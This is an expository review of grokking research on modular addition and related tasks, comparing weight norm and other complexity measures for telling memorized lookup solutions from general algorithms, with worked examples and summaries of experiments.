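# Complexity and compression measures for telling lookup solutions from general algorithms in neural networks

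## Lookup tables, general rules and the modular addition task

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples with known answers. In a *lookup solution*, or memorizing solution, the weights store these answers case by case, as a lookup table does, and the network fails on unseen inputs. A *general solution* computes a rule that gives correct answers both for the training examples and for inputs outside the training set. Researchers have proposed several quantities for telling which kind of solution a network has reached without using a test set. They usually try these quantities on modular addition, a small arithmetic task.

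Accuracy on the training examples doesn't show whether a network has learned a general rule or stored the answers. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with every label replaced by a random one. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly under the same training settings. There was no rule connecting pictures to labels, so the networks must have stored the pairings. When trained on the original labels, the same networks also reach low training error, but they do well on test pictures too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares the two outcomes in a small table, where the entries for training error are the same.

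A network can also combine a lookup table with a general rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit that share one network, where a *circuit* is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into outputs. Both circuits get the training examples right. In the paper's simplified model, their outputs are added together, so one can strengthen as the other weakens while training accuracy stays at 100%.

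### A task with every answer known

Modular addition takes two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and returns the remainder of a + b after division by p, as when adding hours on a clock. There are p × p possible pairs, so an experimenter can train a network on a random fraction of them and test it on all the rest, which few realistic tasks allow. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a range of such operations and compared the task to filling in the blanks of an operation table, as in a Sudoku. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or order, so it can learn that 8 comes after 7 only from the training pairs.

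A much-used version of the task comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They set p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them, about 3,800. Their network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the architecture behind today's language models. Other groups use a plain two-layer network, whose weights are easier to analyse. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit formulas for weights with which such a network answers every pair correctly, and reports that training produces roughly those weights. The task is still used in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which runs its main experiments on addition modulo 31, with 40% of the pairs held out.

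Most of these experiments apply *weight decay*, a training rule that pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. Varma and colleagues write it as a penalty added to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The penalty is half the sum of all squared weights, times a constant that sets its strength. A weight that does nothing to reduce the rest of the loss therefore shrinks away, while a useful one settles at the size where shrinking it further would raise the rest of the loss by more than it lowers the penalty. "Weight decay" can refer to either of two procedures, which differ under the popular optimizer Adam. One adds the penalty's gradient to the loss gradient before Adam rescales it, and the other, used in the variant AdamW, shrinks the weights directly. *Grokking Can Be Steered* finds that its results depend on which procedure is used.

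### The grokking curve

The best-known run of Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, a close relative of addition. Apart from zero, division modulo 97 is subtraction modulo 96 with the symbols renamed. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting the embeddings, on half of the pairs. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out pairs barely changed until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The loss on those pairs rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall. They called this sudden rise in held-out accuracy, long after training accuracy has become perfect, *grokking*.

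The run is an extreme case, because Power and colleagues switched weight decay off and raised the step budget tenfold to show how late generalization can begin. They used weight decay in most of their other runs. On one task, the composition of permutations of five objects, it more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. On the same task, with around 25 to 30% of the table in training, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, later fitted a power law to 384 configurations of a small network on modular arithmetic. Doubling the data made generalization come about four times sooner, while doubling the width made it come only about 1.2 times sooner.

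The networks that Power and colleagues trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 failed to generalize within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table. They fitted the training examples without learning a general rule, which makes them one of the clearest examples of a lookup solution in the literature.

Reports conflict on whether grokking needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' transformers grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization, but the two-layer networks in *Grokking modular arithmetic* grokked under plain gradient descent. The set-ups differ, so both results are probably correct. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) analysed a model simple enough for proofs and found that it doesn't need weight decay to grok, and that too much weight decay prevents it from generalizing. They also warn that different mechanisms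 can produce similar-looking curves. A delayed rise in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence about what changed inside the network.

### The rule that networks find

For modular addition, researchers have looked inside. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm in their transformer from its weights, and it turned out to be trigonometry. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and place each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p. The network's first layer stores the sine and cosine of that angle for every n. Later layers combine them by the identities

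cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

and so obtain the position of a + b on the circle. Whole turns make no difference to a position on a circle, so the remainder takes care of itself. The last layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the right remainder.

For 100 + 50 modulo 113 with k = 14, the number 100 sits at 44/113 of a turn and 50 sits at 22/113. Their sum is 66/113 of a turn, the position of 37, which is the correct answer. One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but the margin is small. The numbers 29 and 45 are only 1/113 of a turn from 37 and score 0.998, while 37 scores 1. Using several frequencies widens the margin. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With equal weight on each, 37 scores 5, while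 29 and 45 score about 1.4.

They tested this interpretation by removing frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five raised the loss significantly, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Two of their progress measures, restricted and excluded loss, apply the same deletions during training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related arrangement in a two-layer network, where each neuron settles on a single frequency and the neurons together produce the correct sum by something like a majority vote.

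Networks can learn more than one general rule for this task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) shows that networks much like Nanda's can learn a different procedure from the Clock method just described, called Pizza, and that some run several imperfect copies of it in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both procedures are versions of a more abstract scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The existence of a trigonometric solution does not explain why training arrives at it, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain this. All these procedures work on pairs that were never in the training set, which is the property that matters for telling a rule from a lookup table.

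### What a table costs

A lookup table stores each answer separately, and specifying one of p equally likely answers takes log₂ p bits. For p = 113 that is about 6.8 bits per entry, so the full table of 12,769 entries takes roughly 87,000 bits. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 20% of this table, about 2,550 pairs, whose answers take about 17,400 bits to store. Each additional training pair adds about 6.8 bits to the table, but the trigonometric rule stays the same size. Specifying five of the 56 distinct frequencies takes fewer than 30 bits, and the procedure for using them is fixed.

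Those 30 bits are enough to write the rule down, but a network encodes it in thousands of imprecise weights that also contain remnants of their random initialization. Nobody can read the short description directly from these weights, yet a complexity measure still has to distinguish the rule from a lookup table.

An intermediate solution is a table that treats (a, b) and (b, a) as one entry, since a + b = b + a. This cuts the full table to 6,441 entries and about 44,000 bits without any rule for addition. The two-layer network of He and colleagues, which first adds its two inputs together, behaved similarly in its memorizing stage. It got the mirror images of its training pairs right but failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders.

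The transformer of Nanda and colleagues is large enough to store the lookup table, so limited capacity does not force it to learn a general rule instead. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on random labels to measure their storage capacity and found about 0.785 bits per parameter. At that rate, the 17,400-bit table fits into about 22,000 parameters. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues has about ten times as many, enough to store the full table twice. This is only a rough estimate, because the rate comes from a slightly different architecture.

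A network with enough capacity to store a lookup table won't necessarily learn one, either. On modular division, Song and Ye found that smaller networks often generalized without delay, even when their estimated capacity exceeded the size of the table. Larger networks memorized first. Their explanation is that larger networks memorize faster, and that grokking begins near the network size at which memorizing becomes faster than generalizing. Across ten primes, the predicted sizes were in almost the same order as the observed ones, but were about 48% too high.

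### The hypothesis and the four measures

A network that moves from a long lookup table to a short rule should become simpler. DeMoss and colleagues hypothesize that complexity rises while a network memorizes and falls when it generalizes. They point out that a lookup table compresses nothing, because describing the table takes as much space as it saves in describing the answers.

Four computable measures of complexity have drawn most of the attention. The *weight norm* is the square root of the sum of all squared parameters, and *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) bases its explanation of grokking on how training and test loss depend on it. The *effective rank* of a weight matrix is the exponential of the entropy of its normalized singular values, roughly a smooth count of the independent directions the matrix uses. The *description length*, in a two-part code, is the number of bits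 needed to transmit the model plus the data encoded with the model's help. The *local learning coefficient* comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings do the same thing. It is the exponent that determines how fast the volume of low-loss weights around a solution shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks. A lower coefficient means a simpler solution, and *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* (2026) cites an account of grokking that ranks memorizing and generalizing solutions by this coefficient.

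Real training runs only loosely follow the sequence of table first and rule second. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, memorization took the first 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data. The trigonometric circuit then formed gradually until about epoch 9,400 while test loss stayed flat, and test performance jumped only as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) reports that the two processes ran together on another task, filling in the score matrix for aligning two short strings. Each answer had four random bits attached, which a network can only memorize. Early in the transition, accuracy on the training matrices was roughly the sum of accuracy on unseen matrices and accuracy on the random bits, as if a partial rule and a partial table were each contributing. A good complexity measure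 might therefore start to fall well before test accuracy changes, and that gap in timing would not by itself be evidence against the measure.

On modular addition, test accuracy is enough to show whether a network generalizes, because the test set holds every pair left out of training. The four measures would be useful where no adequate test set exists, or where it is unclear why a network succeeds or fails. The reason can be unclear even on modular addition. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on this task with so many wrong labels that they scored 0.40%. An idealized network built from their phases, the angular offsets of the waves in their weights, scored 95.8%. Judged by test accuracy, the original networks were pure lookup solutions, though their weights already contained most of the rule.

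## Why weight decay can favour a rule over a table

The weight norm, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²), is the simplest of the four measures to compute, since it needs only one pass over the weights and no data. The weight-decay penalty is (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the strength of the decay. Once a network fits its training examples, weight decay moves it towards the smallest-norm weights that still fit them, and this has been proved under some conditions. Whether the smallest-norm fit is a general rule or a lookup table depends on the task, the amount of data and the architecture.

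### Sliding along the set of perfect fits

In the limit of very small training steps, the weights move with velocity −∇F(w) − λw, where F is the training loss without the penalty. Early in training, the gradient ∇F is much larger than λw, and the weights move toward nearby values that fit the data. A large network has more parameters than this requires, so the weights with zero loss usually form a continuous surface. On this surface ∇F is zero, which leaves only −λw, pointing toward the origin. If the weights move off the surface, the loss rises and the gradient pushes them back. The gradient does not oppose movement along the surface, so the weights follow the part of −λw that runs along it.

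*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that has three weights and the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The task is to add three numbers, and the only training example has inputs 1, 1, 1 and target 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example, and they form a plane. If training first reaches (4, 1, −2), weight decay pulls the weights along −(4, 1, −2), which splits into −(1, 1, 1), perpendicular to the plane, and −(3, 0, −3), within it. The loss cancels the first part, and the second moves the weights straight to (1, 1, 1), reducing the squared norm from 21 to 3. For the unseen inputs 2, 0, 0, the model's output changes from 8 to 2, the correct sum.

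This result depends on the task happening to match the model. If the task had been to triple the first number, the training example would have been the same and weight decay would have led to the same weights, but those weights would have given wrong answers on most other inputs.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that, for a wide class of losses, training has two stages when the weight decay strength λ is very small. At first the weights closely follow the path they would take without weight decay. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along the surface of weights that fit the training data, in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. The proof assumes that this surface is smooth and that, without weight decay, the weights would settle at a finite point.

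Training on modular addition with cross-entropy, the usual loss, violates the second assumption. Cross-entropy keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in its correct answers, so without weight decay the weights grow indefinitely. Boursier and colleagues also point out that their theorem concerns only optimization, so it doesn't imply that test loss falls during the drift.

### How the norm sets the delay

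The norm account of grokking goes back to *Omnigrok*, which plots loss against weight norm. At each norm, Liu and colleagues searched for the weights with the lowest training loss, then recorded the training and test loss for those weights. The training curve is L-shaped, with high loss when the norm is too small to fit the data and loss close to zero at all larger norms. The test curve is U-shaped, with its lowest point near some norm w_c. At norms well above w_c, a network can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still fail on new inputs.

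A network that starts at a norm w₀ above w_c quickly finds a nearby fit. From then on, if the training loss stays negligible, weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor:

‖w(t)‖ ≈ w₀ e^(−λt)

The norm reaches w_c after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/λ. Starting from twice w_c, this takes 0.69/λ, and starting from four times w_c takes only twice as long. Cutting λ tenfold makes the time ten times longer.

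Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to reproduce another network's outputs from 100 examples. With initial weights at twice the usual size, it failed to generalize without weight decay, generalized late with weak decay and generalized sooner with strong decay. With initial weights at half the usual size, it always generalized quickly. For the larger initial weights, the time to fit the training data did not depend on the weight decay strength λ, while the time to generalize was proportional to 1/λ. A transformer trained on addition modulo 113 followed the same 1/λ relation over roughly two orders of magnitude.

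They also produced grokking on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by training on 1,000 of the 60,000 images and enlarging the initial weights. The relation held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1 in this experiment. With weaker decay, the network generalized sooner than the formula predicts, so weight decay was probably not the only thing that helped it reach a better solution.

Networks grok modular addition even when their weights start at an ordinary size, and their explanation resembles the contrast between a table and a rule. If the network represents the numbers by random vectors, its later layers have to classify about p² pairs. Arranging the vectors so that their sums are meaningful leaves only about p cases, for which a smaller norm is enough. An ordinary starting norm is therefore too large for this arrangement. In their transformer run, the norm rose during memorization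 and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. Keeping the norm fixed at a somewhat reduced value nearly removed the delay between memorization and generalization.

The value of w_c changes with the setting. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, recorded the norm at which small networks grokked on modular addition. For a given modulus and weight decay, this norm varied by only 1–2% as the share of pairs used for training rose from 30% to 65%. But it was about 63 at a weight decay of λ = 0.3, 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3, and it rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97. A network whose norm has fallen to 60 would already have grokked at λ = 0.3 but not yet at λ = 3. A single reading of the norm is therefore of little use without comparison runs in the same setting.

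### The price of a circuit

The formula for the delay assumes that good solutions have a smaller norm. Varma and colleagues explain why a rule might need less norm than a table. Once a network gets all training answers correct, multiplying its logits (the scores it gives to candidate answers) by any factor above 1 lowers the cross-entropy loss. This creates pressure towards larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large logits from a small norm, and argue that weight decay shifts strength from inefficient circuits to efficient ones.

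The argument takes only a little algebra. Suppose a memorizing circuit and a general circuit produce identical logits on the training examples. Let P_m and P_g be the norms they need for logits of a standard size, and let m and g be the strengths at which they run. The training loss then depends only on the sum g + m. In the simplest case the norm of each circuit is proportional to its strength, and the penalty is

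(λ/2)(g²P_g² + m²P_m²)

Now move a little strength from the memorizing circuit to the general one, keeping the sum fixed. The training loss stays the same, and the penalty falls as long as gP_g² is smaller than mP_m². The best division is therefore

g/m = P_m²/P_g²

If the memorizing circuit needs twice the norm, the general circuit ends up four times as strong.

Multiplying all the weights of a simple κ-layer network by c multiplies its outputs by c^κ, so with several layers the norm grows more slowly than the strength, as the strength to the power 1/κ. Varma and colleagues prove that the ratio then becomes (P_m/P_g)^(2κ/(2−κ)) for κ below 2, and that for κ of 2 or more, the circuit that needs less norm for a given strength produces the whole output. Their simulation used κ = 1.2, where a twofold difference in norm gives a ratio of eight to one.

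Varma and colleagues' simulation reproduced the grokking curve when the general circuit needed less weight norm than the memorizing circuit to produce the same outputs, but was slower to learn. When they made the general circuit need more norm, it never grew. When they let both circuits learn at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. Grokking in this model therefore requires the general circuit to both need less norm and learn more slowly. The theory explains the difference in norm, but they leave open why general circuits develop more slowly.

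### The critical dataset size

Each new training example increases the norm a table needs, P_m, just as it increases the number of bits needed to describe the table. A rule already gives the right answer for the new example, so the norm it needs, P_g, stays the same. The table needs less norm than the rule when there are only a handful of examples, but more when there are enough of them. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which P_m = P_g the critical dataset size, D_crit.

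They assume only that P_m rises with the number of examples D. To see how the crossing works, suppose that each stored example adds the same amount c to the squared norm, so that P_m² = cD. Then D_crit = P_g²/c, and the simplest version of the ratio becomes

g/m = D/D_crit

The weight decay λ affects how large the logits become and how long the shift takes, but not which circuit has the smaller weight penalty.

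"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measures separately how much parameter norm memorization and the general rule need to produce a given logit, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels could only memorize. The networks that used only the rule were trained on large datasets and checked to confirm that more than 95% of the size of their logits came from the trigonometric algorithm. For a given logit, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the number of training examples, while that of the general networks stayed flat. The results varied widely between random seeds, and some memorizing networks needed less norm than general ones. Even on this task, the norm needed for a given logit can't reliably classify a single network.

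### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The theory predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. If training continues on fewer than D_crit examples, the table needs a smaller weight norm than the rule, and weight decay should shift strength back to the table. Varma and colleagues named this *ungrokking* and tested for it. They trained networks on all the pairs until the networks answered every one correctly, then continued training on a subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect.

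The networks switched sharply from keeping the rule to losing it at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay tested, as the algebra implies. New data can't have displaced what the networks had learned, because the subsets contained only pairs they had already been trained on. Ungrokking also appeared on many of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks tested.

Near D_crit, the two circuits need about the same parameter norm to produce the same outputs. If κ is below 2, both should remain and test accuracy should settle at an intermediate level, an outcome they called *semi-grokking*. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. They ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one that settled at 83% test accuracy. Another run, on 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% for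 ten million epochs, then rose to 100% just as its parameter norm suddenly dropped. They suspect that training had found a version of the general circuit that needed a smaller norm.

The critical size, D_crit, also depends on the weights a network starts with. Networks that started from the rule settled at about 70% accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach that accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that D_crit is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. They also accept that their explanation is incomplete, since some networks grok without weight decay.

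The size of the crossing point shows how much weight norm differs from a count of bits. The trigonometric rule takes fewer bits than five stored answers, but in these transformers it seems to require as much weight norm as somewhere between 800 and 2,000 stored answers. Below that range, a lookup table has the smaller norm.

### What the smallest-norm solution looks like

Varma and colleagues measured efficiency in trained networks. Other researchers have derived what a minimum-norm solution must be. For classification, the relevant quantity is the *margin*, the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit among the wrong answers. A maximum-margin network reaches a given margin on every training example with the smallest possible norm. As weight decay shrinks toward zero, the best solutions of the penalized training problem approach this maximum margin.

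*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) applies this to modular addition in a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. With at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, each neuron in every maximum-margin solution uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Weights without this structure can also get the whole table right, but with a smaller margin. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers. It requires 2^(2k−1)(p − 1)/2 neurons, a count that quadruples with each number added to the sum.

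These theorems help explain why networks learn waves rather than some other correct procedure. They don't explain why a network would learn a rule rather than a table, because they assume training on every pair, which leaves no pairs for testing. The norm in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues also adds up the cubes of the neurons' individual norms, whereas the ordinary weight norm adds up their squares.

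### Tables with a cheap rule and tables without one

*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when part of the table is missing. A Latin square is a q × q grid in which each of q symbols appears exactly once in every row and column. The table for addition modulo q is a Latin square, but most Latin squares follow no simple rule. The network has one hidden layer and is given a random fraction of the cells. The paper considers the smallest-norm weights among all those that score the correct answer at least 1 above any other on these cells. There may be many such solutions, and they may disagree on the unseen cells.

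Their positive result covers the tables of all finite abelian groups, which are systems with an addition-like operation where the order of the two inputs doesn't matter. For any fixed fraction of observed cells, the accuracy of even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches 100% as q grows, with probability approaching 1. The proof has two main steps:

- They construct a network that computes the whole table from about log q frequencies. Its cost, a product of two matrix norms that determines the smallest possible weight norm, grows no faster than q√(log q). No minimum-norm solution can cost more than this.
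- They then bound the number of ways in which a network this cheap could fit the observed cells and still be wrong on a fixed share of the table. Before sampling any cells, they list regions that together nearly cover all such errors. The chance that a random sample largely misses a given region is at most e^(−cq²) for some constant c. The list grows more slowly than e^(cq²), so for large q the sample almost certainly exposes every cheap but wrong solution.

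For a randomly chosen Latin square, by contrast, Gu and colleagues prove that the probability of any learner, neural network or not, reaching a fixed positive accuracy on the unseen cells tends to zero as q grows. The proof is a counting argument. There are at least (q/e²)^(q²) Latin squares, and so many of them fit the observed cells that any single guess is close to only a tiny share. The bound is weak for small tables. At q = 97 with 30% of the cells observed, it excludes only accuracies above about 84%.

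Their experiment at that size gave a much clearer separation. They shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of the table for addition modulo 97 in ten different ways and trained three seeds on each version, giving 30 runs. As controls, they trained 24 networks on eight randomly built Latin squares. Every network saw 2,823 of the 9,409 cells and fitted them. The 30 relabelled-addition runs reached a median held-out accuracy of 1.000, with a worst result of 0.969. All 24 controls stayed below 0.0014, while random guessing would give about 0.010. A network can do worse than guessing by repeating symbols it has already seen in the same row or column, which is always wrong in a Latin square.

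The shuffled tables look as irregular as the controls. Each has more than 9,100 terms when written as a polynomial modulo 97, while x + y has two. Shuffling doesn't change the minimum norm, because the network learns a separate vector for every row and column label, and swapping labels only swaps vectors. The length of a rule's formula can therefore be a poor guide to the weight norm a network needs to implement it.

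These runs don't show that the trained networks reached the smallest possible norm. The theorem also assumes that the training cells are chosen at random. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on addition modulo 97 that excluded from training all pairs in which both numbers were at most 60. Accuracy levelled off at 57%, although the same low-norm rule was available.

A table can also follow a rule only in part. One experiment used a table of 64 symbols, made by combining a two-element group with a random 32-symbol square. With about 30% of the cells in training, the median network placed 98% of the held-out answers in the correct half of the symbols, but gave the exact answer for only 0.3%. It had learned the simple rule that determines the half, but not the rest of the table.

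Every table, even a random one, has a minimum-norm solution. A small norm is a sign of a rule only if the architecture can implement a rule for the task with a small norm, and if the training sample is large and varied enough that the alternatives need a larger one. *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* gives an extreme example of the architecture's effect. Its networks receive each number as a fixed point on a circle, and their neurons raise their inputs to a fixed power k. With k = 2 they can represent addition modulo 97 exactly, but subtraction would need k = 97, and with smaller powers they can't fit its training examples. In the networks of Gu and colleagues, subtraction is addition with the columns relabelled, so it needs exactly the same norm.

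## Experiments in which the weight norm rises or is held fixed

Arguments about the weight norm often mix three claims. The experiments support the claim that the norm affects when a network groks, at least for small networks without normalization layers. They contradict the claim that the norm must fall before a network can generalize. The third claim is that a low norm shows the network has learned a rule, but a low norm is weak evidence of this, partly because networks that compute exactly the same function can have very different norms.

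### One function, many norms

Many networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For a positive input x, a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4 outputs 4 × 3x = 12x, and its weight norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Multiplying the incoming weight by 4 and dividing the outgoing weight by 4 gives weights of 12 and 1. The output is still 12x, but the norm rises to √145, or about 12. Similarly, a whole layer's weights can be multiplied by any positive factor a if the next layer's weights are divided by a. Rescaling can therefore give a network that computes the rule a larger norm than one that stores the table, without changing its outputs.

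The function sets a lower limit on the norm. If the two weights must multiply to 12, their norm is smallest when both equal √12, which gives 4.9. Weight decay pushes the weights towards this balance. With very small training steps, gradient descent on the loss alone keeps the difference between the two squared weights constant, because the loss depends only on their product. Adding weight decay of strength λ shrinks that difference as e^(−2λt), where t is training time. The symmetry is therefore a bigger problem for networks trained without weight decay than for those trained with it for a long time. The calculation doesn't carry over exactly to Adam, the optimizer in most grokking experiments.

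Normalization layers weaken the link further. LayerNorm, a standard part of transformers, rescales a layer's activations to a fixed size, so multiplying all the weights that feed into it by a common factor leaves its output unchanged. The total norm therefore includes many weights whose size hardly matters. Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm and varied the share of pairs used for training. The total norm at which the network grokked varied by 15–17%, while the norm of the last weight matrix, which sets the size of the logits, varied by only 3–5%.

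### Generalizing while the norm rises

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked while its weight norm increased. They explain the delay in generalization without relying on the norm. In their account, the network first fits the training data almost as a linear model would, using its initial features, and only later learns features suited to the task.

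The test set was easy, though. The network trained on 90% of the 529 pairs, so about 86% of the held-out pairs had their mirror image in the training set. A lookup table that ignores the order of its two inputs would get all of those pairs right.

Changing the penalty can also make the norm rise. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. Their network generalized on modular addition while the ordinary weight norm grew. A weaker penalty delayed generalization, much as weaker weight decay does.

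*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) reports a rising norm in a network trained on less than the critical amount of data. A one-layer transformer first grokked addition modulo 113. A second transformer then learned addition modulo 107 from 20% of the pairs, partly by imitating the first network's output probabilities, a method known as distillation. It generalized even without weight decay, and its norm rose throughout. Without distillation, no network generalized from 20% of the pairs within 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay. The experiment shows that a network can reach the rule while its norm rises, but not that it can find the rule alone under these conditions, because the first network supplied information that the training pairs did not.

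In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) used the MNIST image set-up of Liu and colleagues, with a weight decay of 0.01, but subtracted a small multiple of the squared weight norm from the loss to reward larger weights. The norm kept rising while test accuracy climbed late in training. On IMDb film reviews, where Golechha did not add this term, the norm fell as the network generalized. Golechha proposes other measures in place of the norm, including absolute weight entropy.

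Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Two Speeds of Learning* that the delay in the MNIST set-up is an artifact of unusual training settings. The network's internal representations get worse early in training, and its final layer is poorly matched to them. If Chou and colleagues are right, this set-up is poor evidence for or against the norm account.

Each of these experiments has a different weakness, but together they rule out a falling norm as a general requirement. They are weaker evidence against the circuit-efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues, which compares circuits that produce logits of the same size. Under cross-entropy, the total norm can rise because the logits are growing, even if the general circuit needs less norm per unit of logit. This explanation doesn't apply to the network that Kumar and colleagues trained on squared error with fixed targets. The theory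 also gives no reason for a network trained without weight decay to switch from the lookup table to the general circuit.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that rounding errors are one reason weight decay so often seems necessary. Without regularization, rounding errors in the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, can set parts of the gradient to exactly zero. Learning then stops, sometimes before test performance has improved at all.

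Weight decay may thus help by keeping the arithmetic working. It still makes a large difference to how often networks grok. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a 12,000-parameter network trained on addition modulo 10 grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% of runs at a strength of 0.1, and no runs at a strength of 1.0.

### Similar norms, different outcomes

In *Deep Grokking*, Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi (2024) trained two networks on MNIST at each of three depths (4, 8 and 12 layers), one on a smaller set of images and one on a larger set. With 5,000 images, the deeper networks generalized late, in a single rise. With 7,000 images, their test accuracy rose in two separate stages. The weight norm curves for the two training sets nearly coincided and fell smoothly, even when test accuracy jumped, but the rank of the activations in the second-to-last layer differed between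 the two sets.

The norm account predicts overlapping curves because its formula for the shrinking norm doesn't involve the data. Liu and colleagues could reply that more data changes the norm at which good solutions appear. Their explanation of grokking would then still hold, but the norm wouldn't work as a signal, because an observer who sees only the curve can't tell at which norm good solutions appear.

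Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, compared networks with matched weight norms. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalized and removed the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values. They reset the remaining weights to their initial values and retrained this sparse network. It generalized almost as soon as it fitted the training data. As controls, they scaled down the initial weights of full networks to match the sparse network's starting norm. These controls generalized much later, although all the networks ended with similar norms. Networks pruned to the same sparsity before any training didn't generalize sooner either.

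The sparse network had an advantage over the controls because its connections were chosen using a network that had already learned the rule. The comparison shows that the arrangement of weights matters at a given starting norm, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the norm itself.

In another experiment, they started from a network that had memorized its training pairs and searched for weights to remove, without changing any of the others. Test accuracy reached 92% on average after 2,000 epochs. Removing weights also lowers the norm, so this experiment didn't hold the norm fixed, but it showed that the memorizing network already contained a good subnetwork.

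### Clamping the norm

In most of these experiments the norm changed as a by-product of training, but Truong and colleagues set it directly. They first trained a small two-layer network normally on arithmetic modulo 59 until it grokked, and recorded its norm at that point, about 54.6. They then repeated the run with the same initial weights and training pairs. This time, starting at a point after memorization, they rescaled all the weights by a common factor after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple ρ of the recorded value. This *clamp* fixes the norm but still lets individual weights change. The times below are medians over 16 random seeds.

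| Norm held at | ρ | Steps until the network grokked |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks grokked at whatever norm the clamp imposed, so the critical norm is not a threshold that a network has to cross. It is simply the norm that an unclamped network has reached by the time it generalizes. The choice of norm affected the waiting time, which followed a *delay law*:

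T ∝ e^(αρ), with α ≈ 7.5

Each increase of ρ by 0.1 roughly doubles the time. A finer sweep confirmed the exponential form for ρ between 0.85 and 1.25, but at 1.30 the delay was about 30% shorter than the formula predicts. Networks trained with the moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71 had almost the same exponent. A network trained modulo 31 and held at ρ = 0.85 memorized but did not grok within its budget, so lowering the norm doesn't always help.

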